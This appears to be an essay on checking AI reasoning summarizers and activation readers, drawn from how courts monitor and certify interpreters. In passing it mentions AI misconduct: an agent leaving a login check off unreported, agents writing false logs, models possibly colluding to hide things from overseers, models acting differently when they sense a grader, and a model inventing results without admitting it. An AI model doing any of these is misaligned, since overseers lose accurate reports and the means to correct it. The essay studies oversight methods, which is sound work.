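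So the tribunal hired people with the necessary skills but didn't fully trust them. Four of the eight interpreters at the testimony of Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister, came from Japan's foreign ministry, and their former superiors were on trial for their lives. The monitors had served the American military or its intelligence agencies, but it didn't fully trust them either. During the war, the American government had interned all three of the people who monitored Tojo's testimony.

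People at each higher level had more authority but usually knew less Japanese. David Itami, the leading monitor, knew the language very well, having lived in Japan from age 3 to 19. Sho Onodera had gone to school there for seven years and Lanny Miyamoto for five. Some of the interpreters thought Miyamoto's Japanese was too weak for the job. Captain Edward Kraft, the language arbiter during Tojo's testimony, had studied elementary Japanese for one year.

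Takashi Oka, one of the interpreters, said long afterwards that the monitoring "was a political matter". The tribunal may have wanted to discourage interpreters from helping the defendants, and to avoid seeming dependent on citizens of a defeated country. Those aims are reasonable, but a monitor chosen to serve them may not be good at finding errors.

Kraft's predecessor, Major Lardner Moore, spoke fluent Japanese. He said he let the other two board members agree on a translation and only announced it. That arrangement relied on one expert from each side, much as diplomats do. Takeda also compared sessions under the two arbiters and found no clear sign that monitors behaved differently when their superior could understand them.

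### What the monitors corrected

Watanabe counted 2,023 interpreted remarks in Tojo's testimony and 196 interventions by monitors.

| What the monitor did | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 71 |
| Made the wording clearer or more natural | 87 |
| Explained something or gave instructions | 36 |
| Introduced an error | 2 |

Watanabe also found 61 errors that the monitors had left uncorrected. On these figures they corrected 71 of 132 errors, or 54%.

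The real share of errors that monitors caught was probably higher. Takeda listened to the surviving film, which covers about a fifth of the testimony, and heard monitors whispering to interpreters, who then seemed to correct themselves. In the film, a whisper came before every such correction of the English. Watanabe's figures imply that interpreters corrected their own English for accuracy about 43 times. If monitors prompted all of these, they caught 114 of 175 errors, or 65%.

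The whispers matter most for the English interpretation, which most of the judges relied on to understand Tojo. The monitors openly corrected only 11 errors in it and missed 27, so the transcript may make them look much less effective than they were.

Some of the corrections were important. When the presiding judge asked whether he would be guilty of anything for saying that aggressive war was not a crime, the interpreter left out the "not", and Miyamoto restored it. In another exchange, the prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, suggested that the emperor had thought a procedure strange and had said so to Kido, his adviser. The interpreter instead asked Tojo whether Kido had thought it strange too. Itami corrected the question before Tojo answered.

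But the monitors also changed a lot that didn't need changing. Takeda classified the interventions more strictly than Watanabe and found 51 corrections of errors and 85 rewordings of interpretations that already seemed correct. Miyamoto reworded the Japanese about 15 times per session, compared with 5 for Itami, whose Japanese was much better. Miyamoto worked in only two of these sessions, so the difference may partly reflect what happened in them. Still, it suggests that making many corrections isn't good evidence of a checker's skill.

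Watanabe takes a kinder view of the rewordings. For example, when an interpreter translated "a safe assumption" word for word, Itami replaced it with a more natural Japanese phrase. Such changes could help Tojo understand the questions. Watanabe considers the interpreting of Tojo's testimony fairly good overall and the uncorrected errors minor.

Rewording could also change the question. Keenan asked whether Tojo had advocated peace terms while a huge Japanese army occupied much of China. In clarifying the question, the monitor, Onodera, called the situation "contradicting", a word Keenan hadn't used. Tojo replied that it wasn't contradicting at all, and the interpreter translated his answer, so the judges heard him reject an accusation that had come from Onodera.

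The interpreters rarely resisted bad corrections. Miyamoto changed a correct translation of "turn of events" to "turning point", and nobody objected. When he made the same mistake again, an interpreter changed it back. This was the only time during Tojo's testimony that Takeda found an interpreter challenging a monitor's correction.

One error that the monitors missed shows why a party might want its own listener. Keenan described a figure for Japanese losses as "not at all unimportant". The interpreter told Tojo that it was not important, and also changed 109,250 deaths to 19,250. Miyamoto noticed neither error. A Japanese-speaking colleague of Keenan's caught the first but apparently not the second.

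### When the arbiter can't read the original

The board could help when someone referred a mistranslated word to it. Keenan quoted an English translation of Kido's diary in which the war minister "secretly" recommended Tojo to the emperor as his successor. The word "secretly" could have suggested a conspiracy. Itami pointed out that the Japanese text had *naiso*, and Tojo explained that there was nothing secret about a *naiso*. Kraft later announced "informal recommendation" as the correct translation. Tojo wasn't entirely satisfied, but called it much better.

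A dispute over the word *taian* went worse. The word appeared in a telegram Japan sent to its ambassador in Washington before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Americans intercepted it and translated *taian* as "counterproposal", which Keenan took as a sign of hostility. In court, "counterproposal" was translated back into Japanese as *hantai teian*, a stronger expression than *taian*. Kraft then ruled that the original word was *hantai teian* and that "counterproposal" was the right translation.

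He had compared a translation with its own back-translation, so the two matched. Tojo objected that the telegram contained a different word, and Itami explained that *taian* meant something like a reply to a proposal. Kraft changed his ruling to "opposing proposal", which was hardly different, and the trial moved on.

Tojo could challenge Kraft because he knew the language and had seen the documents. A defendant without that knowledge might have had to accept the ruling. Even when the board was right, it could be slow, as when it corrected an error in another witness's testimony 16 days after he gave it.

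### Comparing two AI systems

A second AI system can check a summary in two simple ways. It can write its own summary of the source, which a person or program then compares with the first. Or it can read the source and the first summary together and look for errors.

A second model that writes its own summary is more independent than one that checks the first summary against the source, because it hasn't seen what the first model included. But most differences between the two summaries will be harmless. A model that checks the first summary can concentrate on specific claims, which helps it find additions and distortions. It may be worse at finding omissions, because the summary directs its attention to what the first model included.

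Suppose an agent turns off a website's login check to run a test and forgets to turn it back on. One summary of the log reads, "The agent tested the new page successfully." A second reads, "The agent tested the new page with the login check off." An engineer who compares them knows which part of the log to open, and finds there that the check is still off, which neither summary mentioned.

The engineer should compare the models' summaries before the models see each other's work. If the models discuss their summaries and write a joint version, it may be better, as it was for Palma and her friend. But the engineer then can't see where they disagreed, and one model may have led the other to drop a correct observation. METR's second analysis agent, for example, would have made an account that was already too mild even milder.

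It also matters who can choose the second model. A company that holds its agents' logs can send them to a model from any supplier. A customer who reads a reasoning summary from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is closer to Witkoff's position, because the company that made the model also supplies the summarizer and doesn't release the raw trace for another model to summarize. These companies may prefer a summary that makes their model look sensible, even though they aren't negotiating against their customers as Russia was against the United States.

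### How much a second summary helps

Suppose two summarizers each miss 10% of the material facts in a set of logs. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given fact is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Some facts are harder to notice than others, though, so the errors will probably be correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one model's misses don't help you predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same facts. If each model misses a share *p* of the facts and the correlation is *r*, then

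chance that both miss a fact = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Of 1,000 facts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both summaries include it | 810 | 855 |
| Only one includes it | 180 | 90 |
| Neither includes it | 10 | 55 |

The first summary omits 100 facts. The second recovers 90 of them if the two summaries' errors are independent, but only 45 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is still enough to make the second summary worth having.

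The middle row is more misleading. The correlated models leave more than five times as many facts out of both summaries, but they disagree half as often, so a manager who sees only the number of disagreements might think they are more accurate.

If the two models' errors are independent, you can estimate how many facts both summaries omit from the facts that only one includes. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations from how many fish they catch twice. You multiply the number of facts that only the first summary includes by the number that only the second includes, then divide by the number that both include. For the independent models, this gives 90 × 90 ÷ 810 = 10, which is correct. For the correlated models, it gives 45 × 45 ÷ 855, or about 2, when the true number is 55.

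To measure the correlation, you need sources for which somebody already knows what the summaries should include. Watanabe had to go through both the English and the Japanese transcripts to count the errors that the Tokyo monitors missed.

The calculation is about omissions, which are especially easy for two models to share. Comparing the outputs exposes both models' errors if one changes 15 deleted folders to 50 and the other changes them to 5, but it doesn't reveal an omission if both leave the deletion out.

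### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so we might expect them to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

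Models from the same company shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. Choosing another supplier may therefore help less than a buyer would expect, especially among the best models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that the mistakes of more capable models were more similar. They adjusted their measure of similarity for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, even if they never get the same question wrong.

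They also had models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The earlier *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found a narrower version of this bias in tests on summaries. Models tended to prefer their own summaries to those by other models or people, and models that were better at recognizing their own summaries preferred them more strongly.

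A company that asks a model to rate a summary that the same model wrote should expect a generous score. This bias probably matters less if the checker has to quote the source passage that supports or contradicts each claim, because a person can then read the passage instead of relying on the score.

None of these results gives the correlation for two models summarizing the same reasoning trace. The 60% is the rate at which models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, so it can't replace the 0.5 in the calculation above. The 2025 results also come from older models, and if the trend with capability has continued, today's best models may share more of their mistakes.

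Adding AI readers doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the sample Chu checked by hand, a pair of AI readers missed more errors than they correctly confirmed, and Li and colleagues' panel of models sometimes did worse than always giving the most common grade. Neither experiment measured the correlation between the readers, and a panel can also fail because each member is poor at the task.

### Where the comparison breaks down

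Two AI models given the same instructions can make the same errors, even if the models are very different. If a company asks both for "the main steps the agent took", both may leave out a warning that the agent read and ignored, because reading a warning isn't a main step. Giving the second model a different job may help more than choosing a different model. For example, one could summarize the log while the other lists everything the agent guessed, ignored or couldn't undo.

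A second model that is much weaker than the first also produces many false alarms. Suppose the first summarizer still misses 10% of 1,000 facts, but a cheaper second one misses 40%, independently of the first. The second includes 60 of the 100 facts the first one missed, but leaves out 360 that the first correctly included. A person who investigates every difference has 420 cases to check, and only one in seven reveals an omission in the first summary. After a few dozen false alarms, that person may stop checking carefully.

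Letting the weaker model correct the summary without asking anyone would be worse. The Tokyo monitors could make such corrections because their versions went straight to the witness or the court, so Onodera's "contradicting" became part of the exchange. A company can avoid this problem by keeping both versions and sending the disputed passage to a person with access to the source.

Agreement between the models can also give false confidence. If an agent produces a false log, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, two accurate summaries of it will agree. Models could also coordinate to hide something, and their agreement would then be no evidence that a summary is accurate.

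A person can check some cases where the models agree, as well as those where they disagree. In the example with correlated errors, both summaries omit the same 55 facts, so checking disagreements won't find them. Reading a random sample of the source could reveal some of them and show roughly how many there are. This takes time, but less than reading the whole source.

All of this assumes that the person who settles a disagreement can understand the source. When the source is an English log, the main difficulty is finding the right passage and enough of its context. But people can't read an activation directly, so if one natural language autoencoder describes a model as suspecting a test and another describes it as confused by the question, a researcher can't tell which is right by looking at the activation. A third autoencoder could break the tie, but it might have learned the same mistake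 as one of the others.

The Tokyo court could ask Tojo what *taian* meant, and he could explain it because he knew the word. A researcher could also ask a language model about its own activations, but the model may not be able to report on them accurately, so the researcher would have to check its answer too.

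## Certifying interpreters and testing AI summarizers in advance

An exam could have exposed Captain Kraft's weak Japanese before the Tokyo tribunal let him rule on disputed translations. American federal courts now have an exam for interpreters, although only for Spanish.

In 1978, the U.S. Congress passed the Court Interpreters Act, which covers criminal cases and civil cases that the federal government brings. The judge must use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available, and otherwise another competent interpreter. Under the Act, the director of the courts' administrative office decides what certified interpreters must be able to do.

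### The federal exam

Candidates first take a multiple-choice test of their English and Spanish. They need 75% in each language, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024). Those who pass can take an oral exam of about 45 minutes. The previous edition (2020) describes the oral exam's five parts in detail.

| Task | Material | Scoring units |
|---|---|---|
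| Read an English document aloud in Spanish | About 230 words | 22 |
| Read a Spanish document aloud in English | About 230 words | 22 |
| Interpret a lawyer's speech into Spanish while listening | About 840 words, at 120 words a minute | 65 |
| Interpret a witness's testimony in both directions, in turns | Up to 50 words at a time | 76 |
| Interpret rapid questions and answers into Spanish while listening | About 600 words, at up to 160 words a minute | 35 |

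A scoring unit is a word or phrase that examiners pick in advance because it tests something interpreters get wrong. Some units are false friends, like *intoxicado* and "intoxicated". Others are numbers, swear words, or intensifiers such as "absolutely". Still others are words that are easy to drop because of their position, such as the second adjective in a string. The examiners take most of the texts from real court transcripts. Raters work from a guide with examples of right and wrong answers for each unit.

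The pass mark is 80%, or 176 of the 220 units. Because the oral exam has a single overall mark, a candidate could get every unit in one of the two documents wrong and still pass by getting 89% of the rest right.

Marking only selected words also makes additions hard to catch. If a candidate adds that a car had a dented door, which the witness never mentioned, and no scoring unit is nearby, the count stays the same. Raters also judge the performance as a whole, but according to the 2020 handbook, this has rarely lowered anyone's score.

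The courts have worked hard to make marking consistent. In 2020, two certified interpreters marked each recording. By 2024, three raters marked each part and a lead rater checked their scores, so up to 16 people could contribute to one result.

Few candidates pass court interpreter exams. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts certified just over 1,360 interpreters between 1980 and early 2024, or about 31 a year. Norton Tooby says only a small percentage of candidates succeed. New Jersey Courts warn candidates for the state's oral exam that 89% fail, and that being bilingual doesn't make them likely to pass. In NAJIT's *Federal Interpreters or Bust!* (2017), Athena Matilsky writes that only four people in New Jersey passed the federal exam in 2013, the year she passed with a mark in the "very low 80s".

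The courts began offering both stages of the exam every year, instead of alternating them, to enlarge the pool (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Registration Open for the Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*, 2025).

### Languages without an exam

A Hmong interpreter can't take the federal certification exam, however good they are. *Interpreters in Federal and New York State Courts*, by the Advisory Group to the New York State-Federal Judicial Council, classes interpreters without certification as "professionally qualified" if, for example, they have passed the State Department's conference exam or the United Nations' interpreting test. If none are available, the court can use a "language-skilled" interpreter with no such qualification. Daily rates in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters* follow the same ranking, at $566 for certified interpreters,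 $495 for professionally qualified ones and $350 for the rest.

California certifies interpreters in 12 languages, including Punjabi and Eastern Armenian. Interpreters of other languages must pass an oral proficiency exam instead of the interpreting exam to become "registered", according to the Judicial Council of California's *Distinction Between Certified and Registered California Court Interpreters* (2025).

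Australia has a single national body, NAATI, which certifies interpreters in dozens of languages. Its certificates last three years. To renew them, interpreters must show that they have kept working and training.

### What the oath adds

Passing an exam shows that someone can interpret accurately, but not that they are willing to. Federal courts therefore have most interpreters swear an oath on the record before a proceeding begins. The Advisory Group to the New York State-Federal Judicial Council explains that the oath makes them officers of the court, with a specific duty to interpret accurately. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, such as having worked on the case before.

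These duties matter most when the court has little choice of interpreter. For a rare language, the same person may have to interpret for both the prosecution and the defense, and could accidentally tell one side what they learned from the other.

Interpreters who discover that they made a mistake must tell the judge immediately, even if the proceeding is over. The judge then hears both sides and decides whether to correct the record. This duty is valuable because the interpreter may be the only person who knows about the mistake.

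A company can instruct a summarizer to be complete and accurate, in wording that may resemble an oath. But a reasoning summarizer normally has no chance to notice and report an error after it writes its summary. It also has no license or reputation to lose. The company would have to take on most of these duties itself. It could tell customers when the summarizer comes from the same family as the model it summarizes, and correct old summaries after finding a fault.

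### Do qualified interpreters make fewer errors?

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, though it is more about professional status and training than certificates. In *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012), Flores and colleagues analyzed recordings of 57 visits to two emergency departments in Massachusetts. Of the errors that professional interpreters made, 12% could have affected the patient's care, compared with 22% of the errors made by relatives, staff and others who interpreted instead.

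Training made a larger difference. Professionals with at least 100 hours of it made a median of 12 errors per visit, and those with less made 33. Years of experience had no clear effect. The study was small and didn't assign training at random, so better interpreters may have sought out more of it. The study also provides little evidence on whether people who pass the federal exam do better in court than those who narrowly fail.

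A court that relies on an interpreter's certificate assumes that the exam resembles the work, that the interpreter's skills have not declined since, and that the interpreter tries as hard in an ordinary hearing as in the exam.

Even for human interpreters, the exam is an imperfect match for work in court. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts acknowledges that the lawyer's speech in the exam is slower than real courtroom speech. When the oral exam moved to a new computer system in 2017, candidates told Matilsky that they had to click a button twice between utterances and feared that this had made them less accurate. But nobody can interpret an 840-word speech without understanding it, whereas some tests of AI systems that read activations are much easier to pass without the skill they are meant to measure.

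### Answering without reading the activation

An interpreter who hasn't heard the answer can sometimes guess it. If a witness named Giovanni says where he was born, "Italy" is a reasonable guess.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two older alternatives to NLAs for this kind of guessing. Both insert one model's activations into a second model, which answers questions about them. Patchscopes does this without extra training, at least when the two models are copies of each other. LIT first trains the second model on questions and answers, much like an activation oracle.

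The researchers used questions from earlier studies. For example, the first model might read something about the United States, and the second would have to name the country's currency. They also gave the questions to an ordinary model that could read the text but not the activations. Its average score was as good as LIT's for one model and better for the other.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text alone |
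|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a method can reveal anything beyond the text. LIT could still have been using the activations, so the researchers tested what it might be getting from them. They trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction, and it also averaged 64%. So LIT could have done equally well by recovering the words and applying its own general knowledge, which is of little use to an auditor who already has the text.

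The next test made guessing harder. The researchers invented people and trained the first model on their biographies, which gave details such as each person's country, favorite food and favorite sport. The second model never saw the biographies. LIT got the country right 72% of the time when the details fitted the stereotypes that the names suggested, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details. With made-up people and made-up details, LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong.

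In a reversed test, only the second model had learned about the made-up people, so the first model's activations should have contained nothing about their tastes. LIT still gave the "right" favorite food 45% of the time, drawing on what it had learned in its own training. An interpreter who has read the case file could similarly fill in a witness's answers from memory.

The zeros may somewhat understate how well the two methods work. In a related test, a probe trained on the activations did only about as well as LIT did after its second model was trained on similar biographies, so some of these facts may be hard to read from the activations. The models were small, and the experiments didn't include NLAs.

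### What NLA text revealed about authors

NLAs have since done better on a test with a text-only comparison. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes a test in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, read documents and had to work out a blogger's age group, the period in which somebody wrote a book, or the native language of a person writing in English. The researchers had removed documents that gave the answer away.

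Qwen answered each question from the document and, separately, from NLA descriptions of its own activations at a few random points in the document. The researchers tried 32 wordings of the questions, and with almost all of them Qwen was more accurate using the NLA descriptions alone than using the document.

Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge, meaning something a model has learned but can't or won't state when asked. They chose these traits because knowing them helps a model predict the next word, but the model probably never learned to talk about them during its training as an assistant.

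However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen was from the NLA text. For someone who only wants to know a blogger's age, giving the blog to Opus would work better.

An auditor would use an NLA for a different reason, to find out what Qwen itself has detected. The test supports this use but doesn't quite establish it. The verbalizer worked only from the activations, but it might have recovered some of the text from them and then made its own inferences about the author, as in the reconstruction experiment with LIT. It could have learned to make such inferences during its warm start, when it copied descriptions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

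Another of their tests is closer to an auditor's work. The researchers give Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a *wrong* answer marked. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, an AI judge reads the NLA text and estimates whether the square misled it. The researchers can check the estimate because they also asked Qwen that question without the square. Knowing the question's subject isn't enough to make this judgment, because it depends on how Qwen would have answered without the square.

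Scores on that test rose during the first fifth of the NLA's training and then levelled off. Improvements to the NLA's design didn't help much, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done. Scores for a book's historical period and for describing how Qwen solved a mathematics problem fell later in training, while the reconstructions were still improving. A developer who certified an NLA by its round-trip score could therefore approve a version that was less useful to auditors than an earlier one.

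### When the model changes after the exam

A frozen AI system has an advantage over a certified interpreter because it doesn't get tired after half an hour and will have the same skills in ten years. But companies often replace or retrain their models, sometimes without changing the product's name.

The model that the intermediary reports on can also change. A court interpreter who can follow one Cuban witness can usually follow the next, but an NLA is trained to read the activations of one particular model. Developers routinely fine-tune models, or train them further. If each fine-tuned version needed a new NLA, this would be expensive.

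In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's existing NLA still works after the model is fine-tuned. They used the NLAs that Anthropic's researchers released for four open models, and 20 versions of each model fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model knows a secret word and mustn't say it. The table shows the average change in the round-trip score (FVE) from the original model.

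| Original model | Change on ordinary text | Change on questions about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Three of the NLAs worked about as well as before, and sometimes better. The Llama NLA's score dropped a lot, but it had started higher and remained comparable to that of the NLA for the original Qwen. The result was much worse for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. Its activations had changed so much that the original NLA was no longer usable.

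For Llama, the loss was about four times as large on questions about the secret word as on ordinary text. An auditor who tested the old NLA only on everyday sentences would have underestimated the problem, and auditors usually want to read about the new behavior.

The researchers also tested the text more directly by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and using the NLA to describe the difference. Across positions in the prompt, the descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, even though the prompts never mentioned it. The successes on the two models whose secrets were "book" and "song" are weaker evidence, because the NLAs often produced those words whatever the secret was.

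Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how far fine-tuning has moved a model's activations before reusing an NLA on it. This takes little compute, but it doesn't precisely predict how much worse the NLA will perform. The larger Gemma model's activations moved quite far on questions about the secret word, but the NLA's performance dropped very little.

A reasoning summarizer reads English, so it should handle a new model better. It could still make mistakes if the new model writes in clipped notes or starts using "clean" to mean "delete". Changing the summarizer's instructions could matter as much as changing either model. It makes sense to repeat the test whenever the summarizer, its instructions, or the model it summarizes changes.

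### Trying harder during the exam

Interpreters prepare for certification exams and concentrate during them, but may be less careful on a dull afternoon in court. Even then, a partner interpreter is listening, and lawyers may object to errors.

AI models go through many graded exercises in training. A model that learns to recognize them may learn to do what the grader rewards only when it thinks it is being graded. Bazzani and Mossing mention that Anthropic's researchers, using NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned one. Examiners therefore can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested, though this finding doesn't show that summarizers behave differently during tests.

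A company can also cause the difference by accident. It might run the exam with a generous length limit and plenty of time to reason, then use cheaper settings for millions of customers. Using the product's normal settings in the exam prevents this. To make the exam harder to recognize, the company could mix test traces into the summarizer's ordinary work.

### An exam for reasoning summarizers

The federal exam's main idea is to decide in advance which parts of the source are both important and easy to get wrong, then check how the interpreter translates each one. This transfers well to summarizers, which examiners could test on reasoning traces containing planted facts. The table gives examples from an imaginary agent preparing a sales report.

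| In the trace | What the summary must do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "The March file won't open, so I'll reuse February's figures." | Mention the reused figures | Omission |
| "These are probably euros. I haven't checked." | Keep the doubt | Certainty |
| The agent changes 57 prices | Give the right number, if it gives one | Substitution |
| The agent never tests its formula | Not claim that it did | Addition |

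The last row fixes a weakness of the federal exam. Examiners can't mark a phrase that isn't in the text, but they can leave out something a summarizer is likely to invent. For example, if the text doesn't mention testing, a summarizer may still report it because agents usually test their work.

Each type of error should have its own pass mark. With one overall mark, a high score on numbers could hide the fact that a summarizer drops every expression of doubt. The written federal exam works this way, since a high mark in Spanish doesn't make up for a low one in English.

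The test also needs enough planted facts. A summarizer that omits one material fact in ten has a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 facts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). On 300 facts, even one that omits only 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that the omission rate on facts of that kind is below 1%.

The experiments with activation readers suggest that examiners should first show a model the task and the final answer without the trace, and discard any fact that it can guess. Otherwise, the summarizer could pass without reading the trace carefully. The experiments also suggest that examiners should give credit for specific, correct statements as well as penalizing false ones. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized an NLA's false claims throughout its training, it made fewer of them, but apparently by becoming vaguer. It described one list of indie and folk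 music as a "Music listing involving release or artist context". A short period of similar training at the end worked much better.

Planted sentences may stand out from the rest of a trace and so be easier to notice than real ones. Situations in which models produce such facts themselves would be better. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it made up a result without admitting it. Each log contains something that any reader would want to know, and the examiners know exactly what it is.

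Something similar is possible with activations. Bazzani and Mossing added patterns representing 58 concepts to Qwen's activations and counted how often the NLA's text mentioned those concepts. They left out xylophones because adding that pattern didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones, so an NLA that failed to mention them might have been right.

The questions would have to stay secret. Candidates for the federal exam sign a confidentiality oath, and the courts use several versions and adjust for differences in difficulty. AI developers would need to be even stricter, because a published exam can end up in the next summarizer's training data. They would also need new traces of about the same difficulty each time they update the summarizer, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the summarizer.

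Parts of this exam already exist, such as Chu's ledger tasks for agents' handoff notes. But if OpenAI or Anthropic gives its reasoning summarizer a full exam, the results aren't in OpenAI's o1 and o3 system cards or Anthropic's developer guide.

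## Recordings, corrected transcripts and catalogues of errors

An interpreter who passes an exam can still make mistakes at work, and nobody can check for these mistakes afterwards without a record of the speaker's own words. At the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders in 1945 and 1946, the court recorded the proceedings while interpreters worked between English, French, German and Russian. Interpreters then checked each day's transcript against the recording and corrected it, so judges could later read a corrected version of what they had heard in court.

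Recordings also help a higher court decide whether an error mattered, and they let researchers find out which errors keep recurring.

### What American courts keep

Many American courts keep the record only in English. When a witness testifies in Spanish, the court reporter types the interpreter's words as the witness's answer and leaves out the Spanish. If the interpreter turned "I think it was blue" into "It was blue", an appeal judge will read a confident answer and see no sign that anything is missing.

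The Court Interpreters Act lets a party in a federal case ask for a sound recording of an interpreted proceeding. The judge considers the interpreter's qualifications and experience, whether the language has a certification exam, and how long or complex the proceeding is. A Hmong speaker therefore has a better argument for a recording than a Spanish speaker, because Spanish has a federal certification exam and Hmong does not.

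A California murder case shows how much difference a recording can make. In July 1998, Arturo Juarez Suarez confessed twice to killing four members of his family. An FBI agent interpreted the first confession, which nobody recorded. When he later argued that he hadn't understood his rights, the trial judge had to decide whether to believe the agent. The judge did, as Liu explains in the California Supreme Court's opinion, *People v. Suarez* (2020).

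Police videotaped the second confession, so the defense could challenge the interpreting and the transcript in detail. The trial judge found one significant error in the transcript. It recorded Juarez's answer as "First I was going to take her to see the children", when the words on the tape may have been "first I was going to take the children". The judge pointed this out to the jurors and told them that the tape was the evidence, not the transcript. The defense also presented testimony about other errors. The Supreme Court concluded that Juarez had received a fair trial despite them.

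At an earlier hearing, a witness had shouted something in Spanish around the time of a recess, and the court asked the interpreters what she had said. One remembered "damn you" and several other phrases. The other agreed and added "I hate you" and "Why?"

For the trial, Juarez asked for a check interpreter, arguing that his lawyers couldn't tell whether the translations were complete and accurate. The judge refused because Juarez hadn't shown that he needed one, but allowed the defense to tape the Spanish-speaking witnesses. The Supreme Court agreed that a defendant has to show that an interpreter may be biased or lack skill, which is difficult for lawyers who don't know the language. Juarez did have his own interpreter, and the tapes gave the defense another way to find such evidence, but somebody had to listen to them in time. The Supreme Court ruled that he had forfeited any complaint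 about witness interpreters that he first raised on appeal, and that he hadn't shown that the errors harmed him.

The California Courts of Appeal (2015) explained in another case that this rule gives the trial court a chance to correct errors and stops the defense from saving them up for an appeal. The judges applied the rule strictly. The interpreter had said, "He does not know the exact name of the park", instead of speaking as the witness, and the defense lawyer asked whether the interpreter could use the first person. The judges called this a suggestion, not an objection, so it didn't preserve the issue for appeal.

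Two older California cases had opposite results, partly because of what the courts could check. In *People v. Torres* (1985), the trial court did not swear in the original interpreter. The appeal court considered this harmless because a witness had confirmed the translations after listening to tapes, and the defense could have hired its own expert to do the same. According to an account reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, the defense lawyer in the earlier *People v. Johnson* wasn't fluent in Spanish, and the trial court refused to examine the interpreter's competence. The appeal judges couldn't tell from the record whether the lawyer had been able to cross-examine a Spanish-speaking witness properly, and ruled that using the testimony was reversible error.

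### Finding the error on the tape

A long recording is of little use to a judge who doesn't know the language unless someone shows where the errors are. In *Diaz v. State*, a 2010 Indiana case, a certified interpreter, Courtright, reviewed the recording of a guilty plea hearing. She made a chart with the judge's English beside an English translation of what the hearing's interpreter had told Diaz in Spanish, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices remand to see if defendant had accurate interpreting*.

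A lower court had excluded the chart as hearsay. Case Clips (2010) reports that the Indiana Supreme Court disagreed because the chart illustrated conclusions that Courtright had reached from the recording and could have explained in court. The justices sent the case back to find out whether Diaz had received accurate interpreting. Courtright's chart used a better form of back-translation than Captain Kraft's, because an expert who knew both languages had listened to the original.

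A recording can also settle a dispute over one word. Jose Luis Mendez, who spoke only Spanish, gave a taped police interview in Arkansas about an attack on his former girlfriend. When the detective mentioned grabbing her by the neck, Mendez gave an answer that the prosecution translated as "I did that" and the defense as "I didn't do that". *Jose Luis Mendez v. State of Arkansas* (Baker, 2011) reports that the prosecution's translator worked for the prosecutor's office and had failed the qualifying exam. The defense's translator, who was certified, found "I did that" awkward, so he looked at how Mendez used the same sentence structure elsewhere in the interview.

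The trial judge let the jurors see both translations and choose between them. They convicted Mendez, and he received sentences totaling 60 years. The Arkansas Supreme Court ordered a new trial, ruling that jurors may choose between conflicting translations only if qualified translators made both. The court didn't decide what Mendez had said. He later pleaded guilty to avoid a second trial and received 40 years, according to NWAonline's *Interpretations Raise Cost of Prosecutions*.

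In the headline of a post about the case, Legal Language Services, a language company, blamed the new trial on "Court Interpreter Error." NAJIT's *Interpreter Error?* objects to that description. The disputed translation came from a recorded police interview, and nobody had interpreted the answer live in court, so a better courtroom interpreter wouldn't have prevented the problem.

### Errors that nobody in court noticed

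Appeals reveal only the errors that someone noticed and thought worth contesting. To find the rest, researchers have compared whole recordings with the interpreters' versions.

The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson used more than 100 hours of recordings from federal, state and municipal courts for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990). She compared witnesses' Spanish with the interpreters' English and found many changes that did not alter the facts. Interpreters added or dropped "sir" and "ma'am", inserted hedges, and turned fragments into longer, more complete answers.

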